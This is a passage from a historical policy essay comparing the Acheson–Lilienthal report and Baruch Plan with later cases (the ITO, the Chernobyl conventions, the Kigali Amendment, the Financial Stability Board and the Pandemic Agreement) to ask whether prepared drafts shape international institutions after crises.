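The report is only half complete as a blueprint. It sets out the Authority's functions and powers in detail, but contains no voting rule, governing board or penalties. The consultants had considered even whether countries short of coal should bid against each other for power reactors, but on who would control the Authority they suggested only that a UN body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", might oversee it. They said that nobody had yet begun to write a charter and that the answers had to come from international discussion. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, they were intentionally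 silent on enforcement and avoided commenting on the veto that five great powers held in the Security Council. The White and Keynes plans had at least proposed how members would vote. Whoever presented the atomic plan would have to supply the missing provisions.

### Denaturing

The line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on a technique the consultants called denaturing. Plutonium or uranium-235 would be mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it unusable as an explosive but still usable as reactor fuel. Because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, ordinary chemistry could not separate them. A country that wanted to turn its leased fuel into bombs would need a separation plant, smaller than the one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee but still a major undertaking. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need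 two or three years to make a few weapons.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report warned that a country could remove the denaturant, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. But newspaper readers learned of denaturing without the technical facts, which were secret, and many took it for a complete safeguard.

The State Department published the report on 28 March. On 9 April it issued a statement by twelve scientists whom Groves had called together, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, who had both been consultants on the report (Department of State, 1946). They wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. Denaturing some materials would make a bomb much weaker but would not prevent one from being made.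 The scientists still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part", but said that it could not remove the danger by itself. In June the American delegate told the UN that the public had overestimated denaturing.

Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Their criticism is fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium containing only a few per cent uranium-235, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further.

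The failure of denaturing did limited damage to the plan, because the Authority would still have owned the mines and the plants that made bomb material. Without reliable denaturing, however, it would also have had to run or closely supervise large power reactors, which would have brought it closer to the monopoly that the consultants thought countries would not tolerate. The failure also made the plan easy for opponents to attack, less than two weeks after publication.

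### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, as the American delegate in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report and insisted on shaping the policy himself. He presented his version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the UN commission on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). The table compares the three proposals. Some details of the Soviet proposal come from Zaidi and Dafoe and from *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a newspaper report of Gromyko's speech.

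| | Acheson–Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch's proposal (14 June) | Gromyko's proposal (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining and refining | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies; the form of control varies with the deposit | No international ownership |
| Plants making bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | No international ownership |
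| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's other work | Much the same, with guaranteed access | A committee under the Security Council watches over compliance |
| Punishment | Not specified | Penalties in the treaty for five kinds of violation | Each country passes its own penalties within six months |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect a violator | The veto stays |
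| Existing bombs | The United States may go on making them until some later stage | Production stops and the treaty settles what happens to the bombs, once control is working | Destruction within three months |
| Order of steps | Raw materials, then plants, then explosives | Stages fixed in the charter, with an early survey of ore | Ban first |

Baruch kept most of the structure, including the licences, the spread of plants among countries and the Authority's monopoly on explosives research. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he handed mining and refining to private industry, but his text is vaguer. It calls for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and leaves the arrangement for each mine to depend on geology and economics, which allowed private ownership without requiring it.

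Baruch's larger changes concerned punishment for violations, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had not covered. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country should be able to veto its own. He based this partly on the consultants' estimate that a country seizing a plant would need a year or more to arm itself significantly. The consultants had found this reassuring, but Baruch said that such a country might produce a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and concluded that the UN would have no time to debate.

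Several Americans thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would have collapsed anyway. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the other signatories would then be free to act as they chose, even to declare war. If they were right, Baruch's clause gained the United States almost no security. But it gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to object, since the UN Charter guaranteed the veto. Baruch had also made so much of the issue in public that he would have found it hard to back down.

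Gromyko reversed the order of the American plan by proposing that the United States destroy its bombs first and an international system come later. In a speech that *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported in August, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation between countries could guarantee control. Washington could not accept his plan, because it would have given up its bombs with no way to know whether anyone else was building them.

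### The vote of December 1946

The commission voted on its report on 30 December. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that ten members had approved it and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, had abstained. Some later accounts wrongly place this vote in the Security Council. The commission could only make recommendations, which went next to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

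The consultants' draft evidently shaped the report that the ten members approved, even though the negotiation failed. According to a newspaper account in the Columbia Journalism School's *1946* collection, the report found that uranium and thorium were the key to control, and that an international agency should itself manage the plants that made nuclear fuel and use licences and inspection elsewhere. The report also contained Baruch's ban on vetoes. Less than a year after the consultants first met, most of the commission had accepted their central idea, at least on paper.

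The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission issued two more reports, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu 1972). In the last, in May 1948, it admitted a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Did Baruch's changes sink a workable plan?

A popular explanation is that the original report might have succeeded if Baruch had not ruined it. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, Summerscales (2026) says that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the report but rejected Baruch's plan at once, though he cites no Soviet document for that interest. Better evidence comes from people who heard Baruch's speech. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan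 a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement.

The original report could probably have satisfied Gromyko on two of the three Soviet objections he raised before the December vote. He complained that the commission's report did not place the control system within the Security Council, and that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter. The consultants had suggested the Council as an overseer and had left the veto alone. Gromyko also objected that a ban on atomic weapons should come first, which the consultants had not proposed. Acheson's letter was explicit that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, or at any particular date.

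Wallace's best-known criticism of the Baruch Plan also applies to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before Washington decided whether to continue. Baruch did want an early survey of the world's ore, but the Acheson–Lilienthal report had also put raw materials first, and urged speed there because it would reduce the need for other inspections.

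*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the original proposal, was no less intrusive. It would have let the Authority's geologists return to any region when new knowledge made another survey necessary. The Authority's staff would also have run mines, refineries and reactors inside the Soviet Union, where Stalin opposed even foreign inspectors.

Soviet evidence also suggests that Stalin would not have given up the bomb for an agreement. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway introduces cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. They show the Soviet Union softening its public position after Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary,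 and in November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he had good reason to offer a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan while it went ahead. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

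This evidence is limited because Gromyko was speaking with hindsight and most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, too late to show how Stalin would have answered a softer offer that spring. Still, the Soviet crash programme began before either American plan existed, and it is hard to see which clause would have persuaded Stalin to end it.

If Stalin would have refused both plans, Baruch's changes made almost no difference to the chance of an atomic authority. They may have mattered more for other outcomes, such as whether the two sides reached a smaller agreement and whom the public blamed when the talks failed.

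Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to prevent agreement. They doubt that a better process in Washington would have changed the result, and think it would have taken something much larger, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors, or rough military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as an unacceptable risk, a dilemma that no drafter could easily remove. They also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

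Blaming Baruch also assumes that the original report could have won approval in Washington without him. Truman picked him because he needed the support of Congress, which could block any treaty. A delegate loyal to the consultants might have offered the Soviet Union better terms and then failed to get them ratified.

### Weak support, secrecy and muddle in Washington

Zaidi and Dafoe mainly examine how the American government came to adopt such a radical plan and how firmly it held to it. They find that fear of the bomb and the experience of the war made the plan respectable, but much of its support was tenuous or cynical. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. Some officials backed negotiations because the public wanted them and because the Soviet Union would take the blame if they failed. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to further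 concessions because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, around when Baruch gave his speech.

In a September 1945 survey, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

Secrecy made these judgements worse. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and an official who believed him would have had little reason to trade away the American monopoly. The Soviet Union took four years. Bush and Conant had disagreed with Groves during the war, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. He based his confidence partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders couldn't check his reasoning. Even military planners did not know how many bombs the country had. A plan of January 1946 assumed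 196, but there were only about seven at the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the policymaking "muddled", and Baruch's appointment is their clearest example. The consultants had spent seven weeks learning the subject and persuading each other. Truman then passed their work to Baruch, who chose friends with little knowledge of atomic matters as his advisers. The negotiators therefore lacked the expertise and agreement that the consultants had built up. Scientists who might have defended the report were busy with a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States.

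Timing made this worse, because Washington was already becoming less open to cooperation with the Soviet Union when the consultants finished their report. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spies broke, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow arguing against cooperation. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

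If the consultants' report had been ready in August 1945, it might have arrived while there was still a chance of agreement. Byrnes took a plan for international control to Moscow that December, but it was much less detailed than the report. A full design would have given him more to offer and perhaps firmer support at home. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb that August, so an earlier report would have helped more in Washington, where agreement was already more likely, than in Moscow.

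### What reached the International Atomic Energy Agency

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to regulate and distribute nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority. Like the proposed Authority, it was meant both to promote peaceful uses and to guard against military ones, a combination the consultants had thought would attract better staff than policing alone. It also kept the principle of controlling nuclear material rather than knowledge.

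The idea of international ownership did not last. By the 1950s geologists had found much more uranium than anyone had expected in 1946, so buying or leasing every useful deposit was no longer practical. The consultants had correctly assumed that uranium was indispensable, but their plan also depended on its being scarce enough to control.

The result was close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Countries own their mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and IAEA inspectors check what they do with the material. A country can therefore still use a legal plant for an illegal purpose, as the consultants had warned. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful nuclear work under Eisenhower's programme and later built weapons.

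Inspection has also become more practical than it looked in 1946. Satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling let countries monitor some activities from outside, and IAEA inspectors use instruments, many developed at Los Alamos, that measure nuclear material without damaging it. People who now call for an "IAEA for AI" are borrowing the model of this later agency, which inspects nationally owned facilities, rather than that of the Authority proposed in 1946.

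## Which other crises found a draft ready, and which found none?

While Keynes and White worked on monetary plans, other officials in London and Washington planned an organisation for trade. Governments negotiated its charter for longer than the Fund's, but never set up the organisation. Four later cases, from Chernobyl to COVID-19, differ widely in how much draft text was ready when governments became willing to act.

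### The trade organisation that never opened

Cordell Hull, then a congressman from Tennessee, called for a permanent international trade congress in 1916. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, finds that Hull had no clear idea how it would work. During the Second World War, James Meade, an economist in the British civil service, wrote a much more detailed plan for a commercial union, as the counterpart of Keynes's clearing union. It would set common rules for trade, with escape clauses for state trading and for moderate imperial preference, the lower tariffs that Britain and its dominions gave each other.

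Meade's plan provided the framework for Anglo-American talks in the autumn of 1943. By the end of 1945 the two governments had agreed on proposals for an International Trade Organization (ITO). Britain accepted them partly because the United States had made doing so a condition of a $3.75 billion loan.

At Bretton Woods, the leading powers had settled most of the terms before the other delegates arrived. The trade charter went through three conferences with a growing number of countries. Eighteen attended the first, in London in late 1946, where India, China, Brazil, Chile and others asked for the right to protect new industries with import quotas. The American delegation wrote a chapter on economic development to accommodate them. Twenty-three countries met at Geneva in 1947, and the Americans agreed to further exemptions. Britain was running out of dollars that summer and asked to postpone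 its heaviest obligations. The last conference opened in Havana in November 1947 and finished the charter in March 1948.

The exemptions that kept poorer countries and Britain in the talks made the charter harder to defend in Washington. Toye largely accepts the economist William Diebold's classic explanation that free-trade purists, who objected to the exemptions, and protectionists, who objected to the rest of the charter, combined against it.

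Delay didn't help the charter. President Truman waited thirteen months before sending it to Congress, although Truman (1949) then called membership "an essential forward step in our foreign policy". Other governments waited for the Americans. In May 1949 the Board of Trade's cabinet paper *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949) reported that ratification had been on hold for a year and that the British minister responsible expected a vote in Congress that summer. Congress never authorised membership. When the administration gave up in December 1950, the US State Department's *Circular telegram* (1950) told embassies to stress that the ITO would have needed long consideration by legislatures in many countries. The Press wrote in *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951) that full cooperation had seemed much easier in 1946 than it did in 1950.

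A stopgap agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), survived. The negotiators at Geneva had put their tariff cuts into it because they did not want to wait for the charter. *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017) describes it as a temporary vehicle whose tariff concessions the ITO was supposed to absorb. It combined more than a hundred negotiations between pairs of countries, which took six months. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947), the countries it covered had handled three-quarters of the world's trade before the war.

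GATT's great advantage over the ITO was that the administration could join it without a new vote in Congress, because a 1934 act let the President cut any American tariff by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad. Otherwise it was a poor substitute. It had no permanent secretariat and no way to conduct business between sessions, and governments applied it only provisionally. American officials listed these handicaps in the telegram abandoning the ITO, and proposed a small, flexible organisation to remove them. GATT remained the main set of rules for world trade until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995.

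The years of drafting were still useful, because most of GATT's trade rules came from the draft charter and took effect through an agreement that didn't need the veto player's approval. Minkova (2025), in *Ratification of the ITO Charter in the U.S. domestic political discourse, 1948–1950*, thinks the worst consequence of losing the ITO was an increase in international tension that a trade organisation could have eased. This is hard to test because the Cold War had many other causes and the Soviet Union had stayed out of the trade talks.

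### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the IAEA already had guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents to other countries, and Soviet experts had helped write them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that governments expected a treaty to take a long time and chose to write advisory guidelines first, which might later serve as a basis for one. The IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notification in January 1985.

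The guidelines only suggested arrangements that neighbouring countries might make with each other, and in 1986 the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident.

The treaties followed quickly. The IAEA's board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on two texts by 15 August. On 26 September a special conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a convention on emergency assistance, and 50 countries signed both immediately. The notification convention took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

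The notification convention clearly borrowed from the guidelines. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), an event is reportable if a release has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The first article of the experts' text of August 1986, which appears in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), repeats this phrase and adds "for another State".

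The lists of what a government must report are also very similar. Both include the facility, the time and nature of the accident, its likely development, the characteristics of the release, the weather and water conditions, protective measures outside the plant and monitoring results. The convention's main additions are the cause of the accident and a forecast of how the release will behave.

The convention left out much of what the guidelines had recommended. It leaves joint exercises, cross-border evacuation plans and compatible safety standards to separate agreements between countries. The experts added a legal duty to notify, worldwide membership and a role for the IAEA in passing on warnings. They also had working drafts of both treaties, which the IAEA later published with the guidelines. The guidelines saved the experts some technical argument, but somebody still had to write the treaties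 after the accident.

The convention also kept a weakness of the guidelines, which was that the country that has the accident judges whether the release could matter to other countries. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting Chernobyl on a failure to realise that contamination would leave the country. A government could make the same excuse under the convention. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was asked what difference the convention would have made in April, and replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

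The guidelines were not a blueprint in the strict sense, since they didn't design an institution. The conventions didn't found one either, but gave new work to the IAEA, which was already 29 years old. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that two binding treaties in five months would have been far less likely without the agency, which had members from both Cold War blocs and employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers.

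Other treaties that followed Chernobyl took longer. The IAEA also had a full set of voluntary standards for reactor safety in 1986, but governments did not adopt a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. They adopted a new treaty on compensation for nuclear damage in 1997, and it took effect only in 2015. Governments with reactors evidently found it easier to promise to warn others of an accident than to accept rules on running their reactors or to pay for damage abroad. Having a text ready doesn't explain this difference, because governments had texts on safety and liability as well.

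Accidents at other nuclear plants led to less international action than Chernobyl. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, which The Option Space attributes to the lack of harm outside the United States. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, although the main treaties already existed by then.

### A draft that waited for years without a crisis

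The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone. HFCs are gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted them to replace gases that damage the ozone layer. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues use the Kigali Amendment as their main example of an off-the-shelf agreement, pointing out that a full American-led draft was ready years before governments would accept it. Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states, proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own later that year. The three North American countries kept resubmitting theirs while several large developing countries objected to the cost or argued that greenhouse gases belonged in the climate talks.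 Informal meetings alongside the official ones let governments explore compromises without committing themselves. The negotiators still had to adapt the draft, and the final version gave different groups of countries different timetables.

Kigali is good evidence that a draft can remain useful for seven years if governments keep returning to it, but weak evidence about crises, because no sudden shock preceded the agreement. Its drafters also had an easier task than the designers of a new organisation, because the Montreal Protocol already had a secretariat, regular meetings, trade rules and a fund to help poorer countries. The amendment only had to add another group of gases.

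The Montreal Protocol fits the argument for preparation better. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and the danger became vivid in 1985, when they discovered a hole over Antarctica. By then, The Option Space notes, the UN Environment Programme had already established a framework for negotiation. Governments adopted the protocol in 1987.

### A forum enlarged after Lehman Brothers

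In 2008 governments had an organisation they could enlarge, and they did not wait for a design for a new one. The G7 had created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from G7 countries. In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, the Forum gave finance ministers recommendations for reforming financial regulation.

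Lehman failed on 15 September 2008. In November the leaders of the G20, which includes large developing economies, called for the Forum to take in more countries. On 2 April 2009 they announced that a Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate and all the G20 countries as members, would replace the Forum. That was less than seven months after Lehman's failure, or twenty months counting from August 2007.

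The Board could be set up quickly partly because it needed no treaty. Its members make political commitments and it cannot compel them to act, so no legislature had to ratify its creation. In their Chatham House case studies, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the crisis mainly strengthened existing bodies. They add that governments had similar reasons to act because the crisis hit all the major economies at once and experts understood how it spread. Poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, even where the crisis had harmed them.

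Officials therefore entered the financial crisis without a blueprint, but they already knew each other and had a place to meet and a list of reforms. The outcome was modest compared with the IMF, which has its own money and whose members have legal obligations.

### More than five years to a pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its regulations obliged countries to report outbreaks, but governments had no draft treaty ready on sharing vaccines or paying for preparedness. They managed the pandemic mostly through separate national policies. The official death count is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million, so the shock was far larger than Chernobyl.

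Governments agreed to negotiate a new instrument in December 2021, almost two years after the declaration. They received a zero draft in February 2023, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The 64 months divide roughly as follows:

22 months to agree to negotiate + 14 months to a zero draft + 28 months of bargaining over the text = 64 months

A ready draft would have saved governments at most 14 months if they had started negotiating on the same date. It might have persuaded them to start sooner, and specialists who had worked on it beforehand might have settled some disputes. But the longest stage came after governments had a text. Much of the argument was between richer and poorer countries over who should share vaccines, technology and samples of dangerous pathogens, and on what terms.

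Despite its length, the agreement left much unsettled. Wilkinson and colleagues find that its provisions on fair access to vaccines and lasting finance are either missing or non-binding. Governments also postponed the details of sharing pathogen samples to an annex, which they had to complete before the agreement could open for signature. To explain the poor international response, Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, a weakened WHO and governments that put their own vaccine supply first. A ready treaty text would not have removed these problems.

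### The cases side by side

| Case | Shock | State of the draft | Time from shock to agreement | What governments founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Trade Organization | End of the war, August 1945 | Wartime plans; joint proposals by the end of 1945 | 26 months to GATT; 31 months to the Havana Charter | No ITO; GATT, a provisional agreement without a permanent secretariat |
| Chernobyl | Reactor explosion, April 1986 | Advisory guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | 5 months | Two conventions, with new duties for the IAEA |
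| Kigali Amendment | No sudden shock | Complete amendment from 2009 | 7 years from draft to agreement | Limits on HFCs under an existing treaty |
| Financial crisis | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Recommendations for reform, but no design for a new body | Less than 7 months | Financial Stability Board, enlarged from an existing forum |
| COVID-19 | WHO emergency declaration, January 2020 | No treaty text; zero draft in February 2023 | 64 months | Pandemic Agreement, under the WHO |

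The times are only loosely comparable because the agreements required very different commitments. A government gives up much less by promising to notify Vienna after an accident than by promising to share vaccines during a shortage.

These cases don't show how often a prepared draft succeeds, but a single case can disprove a general rule. The ITO failed despite having a detailed draft and the support of the American administration, so those two things together are not enough. The Financial Stability Board shows that governments can act quickly without a design for a new body if they have an organisation to enlarge, and the Kigali Amendment shows that they sometimes adopt a prepared text without a crisis.

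### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Drafts that become institutions get histories, anniversaries and published archives, while most of the others stay in a file. Anyone who collects well-known examples will therefore find too many successes. Suppose that officials and scholars wrote 100 drafts and governments used 10 of them. If historians remember 9 of the 10 used drafts and 9 of the 90 unused ones, half of the remembered drafts will be successes, although the true rate was 10%. In general:

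apparent success rate = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the true share of drafts that governments use, a is the chance that historians remember a used draft, and b is the chance that they remember an unused one. In the example, s is 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If s and b were both only 0.02, the apparent rate would still be 48%. Because nobody knows b, we can't tell from the famous cases whether governments use one draft in ten or one in fifty.

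Existing comparisons include failures but still have the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that differed in their global impact and in the kind of response. The Option Space uses well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention. Both are reasonable ways to find instructive examples, but they start from crises that people remember, so they would miss a draft that no crisis ever made relevant.

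Any comparison requires the rate of agreement in crises without a draft. Estimates of that rate would probably be too high as well, because crises that led to nothing are easy to overlook.

Some forgotten drafts do appear in the histories of better-known ones. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes proposed a free trade union under the League of Nations, whose members would charge no protective tariffs on each other's goods. It was only a sketch, without the voting rules and quotas of his later currency plan. The League later tried and failed to arrange a more modest tariff truce. Toye attributes the failure mainly to the spread of protectionism after the crash of 1929. Here the crisis made governments less willing to adopt the idea.

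Meade's commercial union was also forgotten, but officials did use it, and it helped move the Americans from separate deals with individual countries towards a common system. The organisation it led to never opened, and far fewer people have heard of Meade's plan than of Keynes's clearing union, which governments also rejected.

The Chernobyl conventions also had a forgotten predecessor. In the mid-1960s the IAEA worked on a multilateral treaty on emergency assistance, but its board concluded in 1967 that governments would not agree to one. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, it instead circulated model agreements for countries to adapt among themselves. The Three Mile Island accident revived interest in 1979, but governments still preferred guidelines to a treaty. By 1986 they had been considering drafts on assistance for about twenty years without adopting a treaty. Newspaper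 reports that year made the preparation look short and successful because they traced the notification convention back to the recent guidelines.

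## Did the drafts decide these outcomes, or did power and interests?

Nobody can count the forgotten drafts, so we can't use a success rate to judge how much drafts matter. Cases that historians know in detail are a better guide, and they have argued most about Bretton Woods. Their four main explanations of its outcome conflict less than they seem to, because some explain why Britain and the United States agreed at all, while others explain why the agreement followed White's plan.

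### American power

A Richmond Fed review describes Benn Steil's *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013) as a story of American power. The United States wanted open foreign markets for its exporters, so it tried to limit other countries' freedom to devalue their currencies and impose tariffs. Bitsen's *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders* puts the historian Richard Gardner's older account in the same category.

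The biggest differences between the two plans support this view. The United States expected to be the main creditor, and the final Articles capped its liability and charged surplus countries nothing. Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, gives ideas more weight than Steil does, but he too attributes the disagreements over the fund's generosity and creditors' duties more to the two countries' circumstances than to their economists' professional judgement.

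Britain also had few alternatives. Some politicians wanted to rely on trade within the empire, but the Foreign Office admitted in a 1942 memorandum that the dominions would oppose this because they could see that Britain was no longer strong enough to defend them. Mikesell adds that Parliament was unlikely to ratify the agreement without an American loan, and that the need for a loan was a hidden agenda in the talks well before the two governments formally discussed one.

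Power leaves much unexplained, though. Ikenberry argues that it explains why the world economy was open but not what form that openness took, because American officials and bankers had several designs to choose from. The State Department wanted free trade. New Deal planners wanted governments to manage their economies for full employment. Many private bankers preferred the economist John Williams's "key currency" plan, which would have stabilised the leading currencies first, with a large loan to Britain, and let smaller countries tie their currencies to these. Bitsen argues that a system less centred on gold would also have suited American interests, and that the United States could even have adapted bancor to preserve its dominance.

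If power decides the outcome, a draft is worth writing only if the strongest government takes it up. Keynes's plan lost even though he was the most famous economist in the world and had admirers in the State Department.

### White's own views

Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, accepts that White's plan prevailed partly because of American economic strength. He adds that White was more committed to multilateral arrangements than Keynes and gave monetary discipline a higher priority. INET's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods*, a critique of Steil, argues that White had the moral advantage because he argued for a system open to everyone while Britain was trying to keep its trade preferences and currency area.

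These views are hard to separate from the interests of White's employer. In his 1998 article, Boughton notes that White and Keynes agreed on the need for an international agency and for controls on movements of capital. They disagreed about how powerful and independent the agency should be. Keynes wanted it to be a counterweight to American economic power, while White wanted it to add to that power and keep the dollar at the centre. We would expect an American official to hold White's opinion.

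Soviet membership is a better test, because many Americans opposed it. White wrote in 1942 that excluding the Soviet Union for having a socialist economy would be an "egregious error". He spent about five months before the conference explaining the plan to Soviet experts, and he got their government to take part despite resistance from Keynes and others. A different Treasury economist might not have made the effort. But White's effort also fit Roosevelt's policy of keeping the four main allies together, and it had little lasting effect because Stalin refused to join.

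On this explanation, the outcome depends on who does the drafting inside the powerful government. Morgenthau put White in charge of all the Treasury's foreign business and said, "I want it in Harry Dexter White's brain." Anyone outside the Treasury with a better design would have had to persuade White.

### A consensus of experts

In Ikenberry's account, the first Anglo-American talks about the postwar economy, in 1941, were about trade and stalled because the State Department wanted free trade and the British cabinet wanted to protect employment. Treasury officials in both countries then moved the discussion to money, where their economists had more in common. The economists wanted stable and convertible currencies, a fund to help countries through deficits, and rules that would leave governments free to pursue full employment. This gave politicians a position between free trade and closed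 economic blocs that enough of them could support.

In July 1942 White told a British official that experts should agree before anyone brought in the policymakers. He thought experts had no need to bargain, because the major countries' long-term interests were the same.

Ikenberry says his argument would fail if political leaders already had well-developed plans and simply hired economists who shared them, or if the leaders would have reached much the same settlement without the economists. The evidence supports him on the first point, since neither Roosevelt nor Morgenthau had a detailed monetary design. But Morgenthau distrusted bankers and recruited economists sympathetic to the New Deal, so he had some influence over what the experts would agree on.

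The second test is harder. In his comment on Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, the British historian L. S. Pressnell notes that British and American experts agreed on principles for trade in the autumn of 1943, as well as making progress on money. Politicians on both sides soon retreated from the trade principles under pressure from interest groups, especially farmers. Although the experts had reached agreement on both subjects, only the monetary agreement led fairly directly to an institution.

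Pressnell also shows that the monetary agreement had little support outside the expert group. Opponents in Churchill's cabinet tried to get their own representative onto the British delegation to Bretton Woods. Even Keynes was ready to recommend rejecting the Fund, until the American Treasury reassured him in mid-1945 about the meaning of one article.

Expert consensus better explains why an agreement on money was possible than why one plan was chosen over the other, since both plans fitted the consensus. If Ikenberry is right, early drafting is valuable mainly for what Kingdon called softening, as long as specialists from several countries take part. Ikenberry thinks no such group of like-minded experts could have formed after the First World War, because experts still disagreed too widely. The failures of the gold standard and of floating currencies between the wars narrowed the range of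 views that experts took seriously, so fewer people would have been ready to agree with a draft written in 1920.

The political scientist John Odell takes the view most favourable to early drafting. In his comment on the same paper, he says that political agendas can shift quickly, and that a sound proposal ready at short notice then has "a competitive edge". He calls his remarks speculations. Of the later monetary plans he lists, governments eventually adopted special drawing rights, the European Monetary System and the 1988 standards for bank capital. They did not adopt target zones for exchange rates or a scheme to retire the dollar as a reserve currency, although experts had worked on those too.

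### Latin American origins

Helleiner's *Forgotten Foundations* traces the Fund and the World Bank to Latin American governments' campaign for an Inter-American Bank and to an American financial mission to Cuba in 1941–42. In his account, development in poorer countries was one of the founders' central concerns, and the negotiations were less Anglo-American than usually described.

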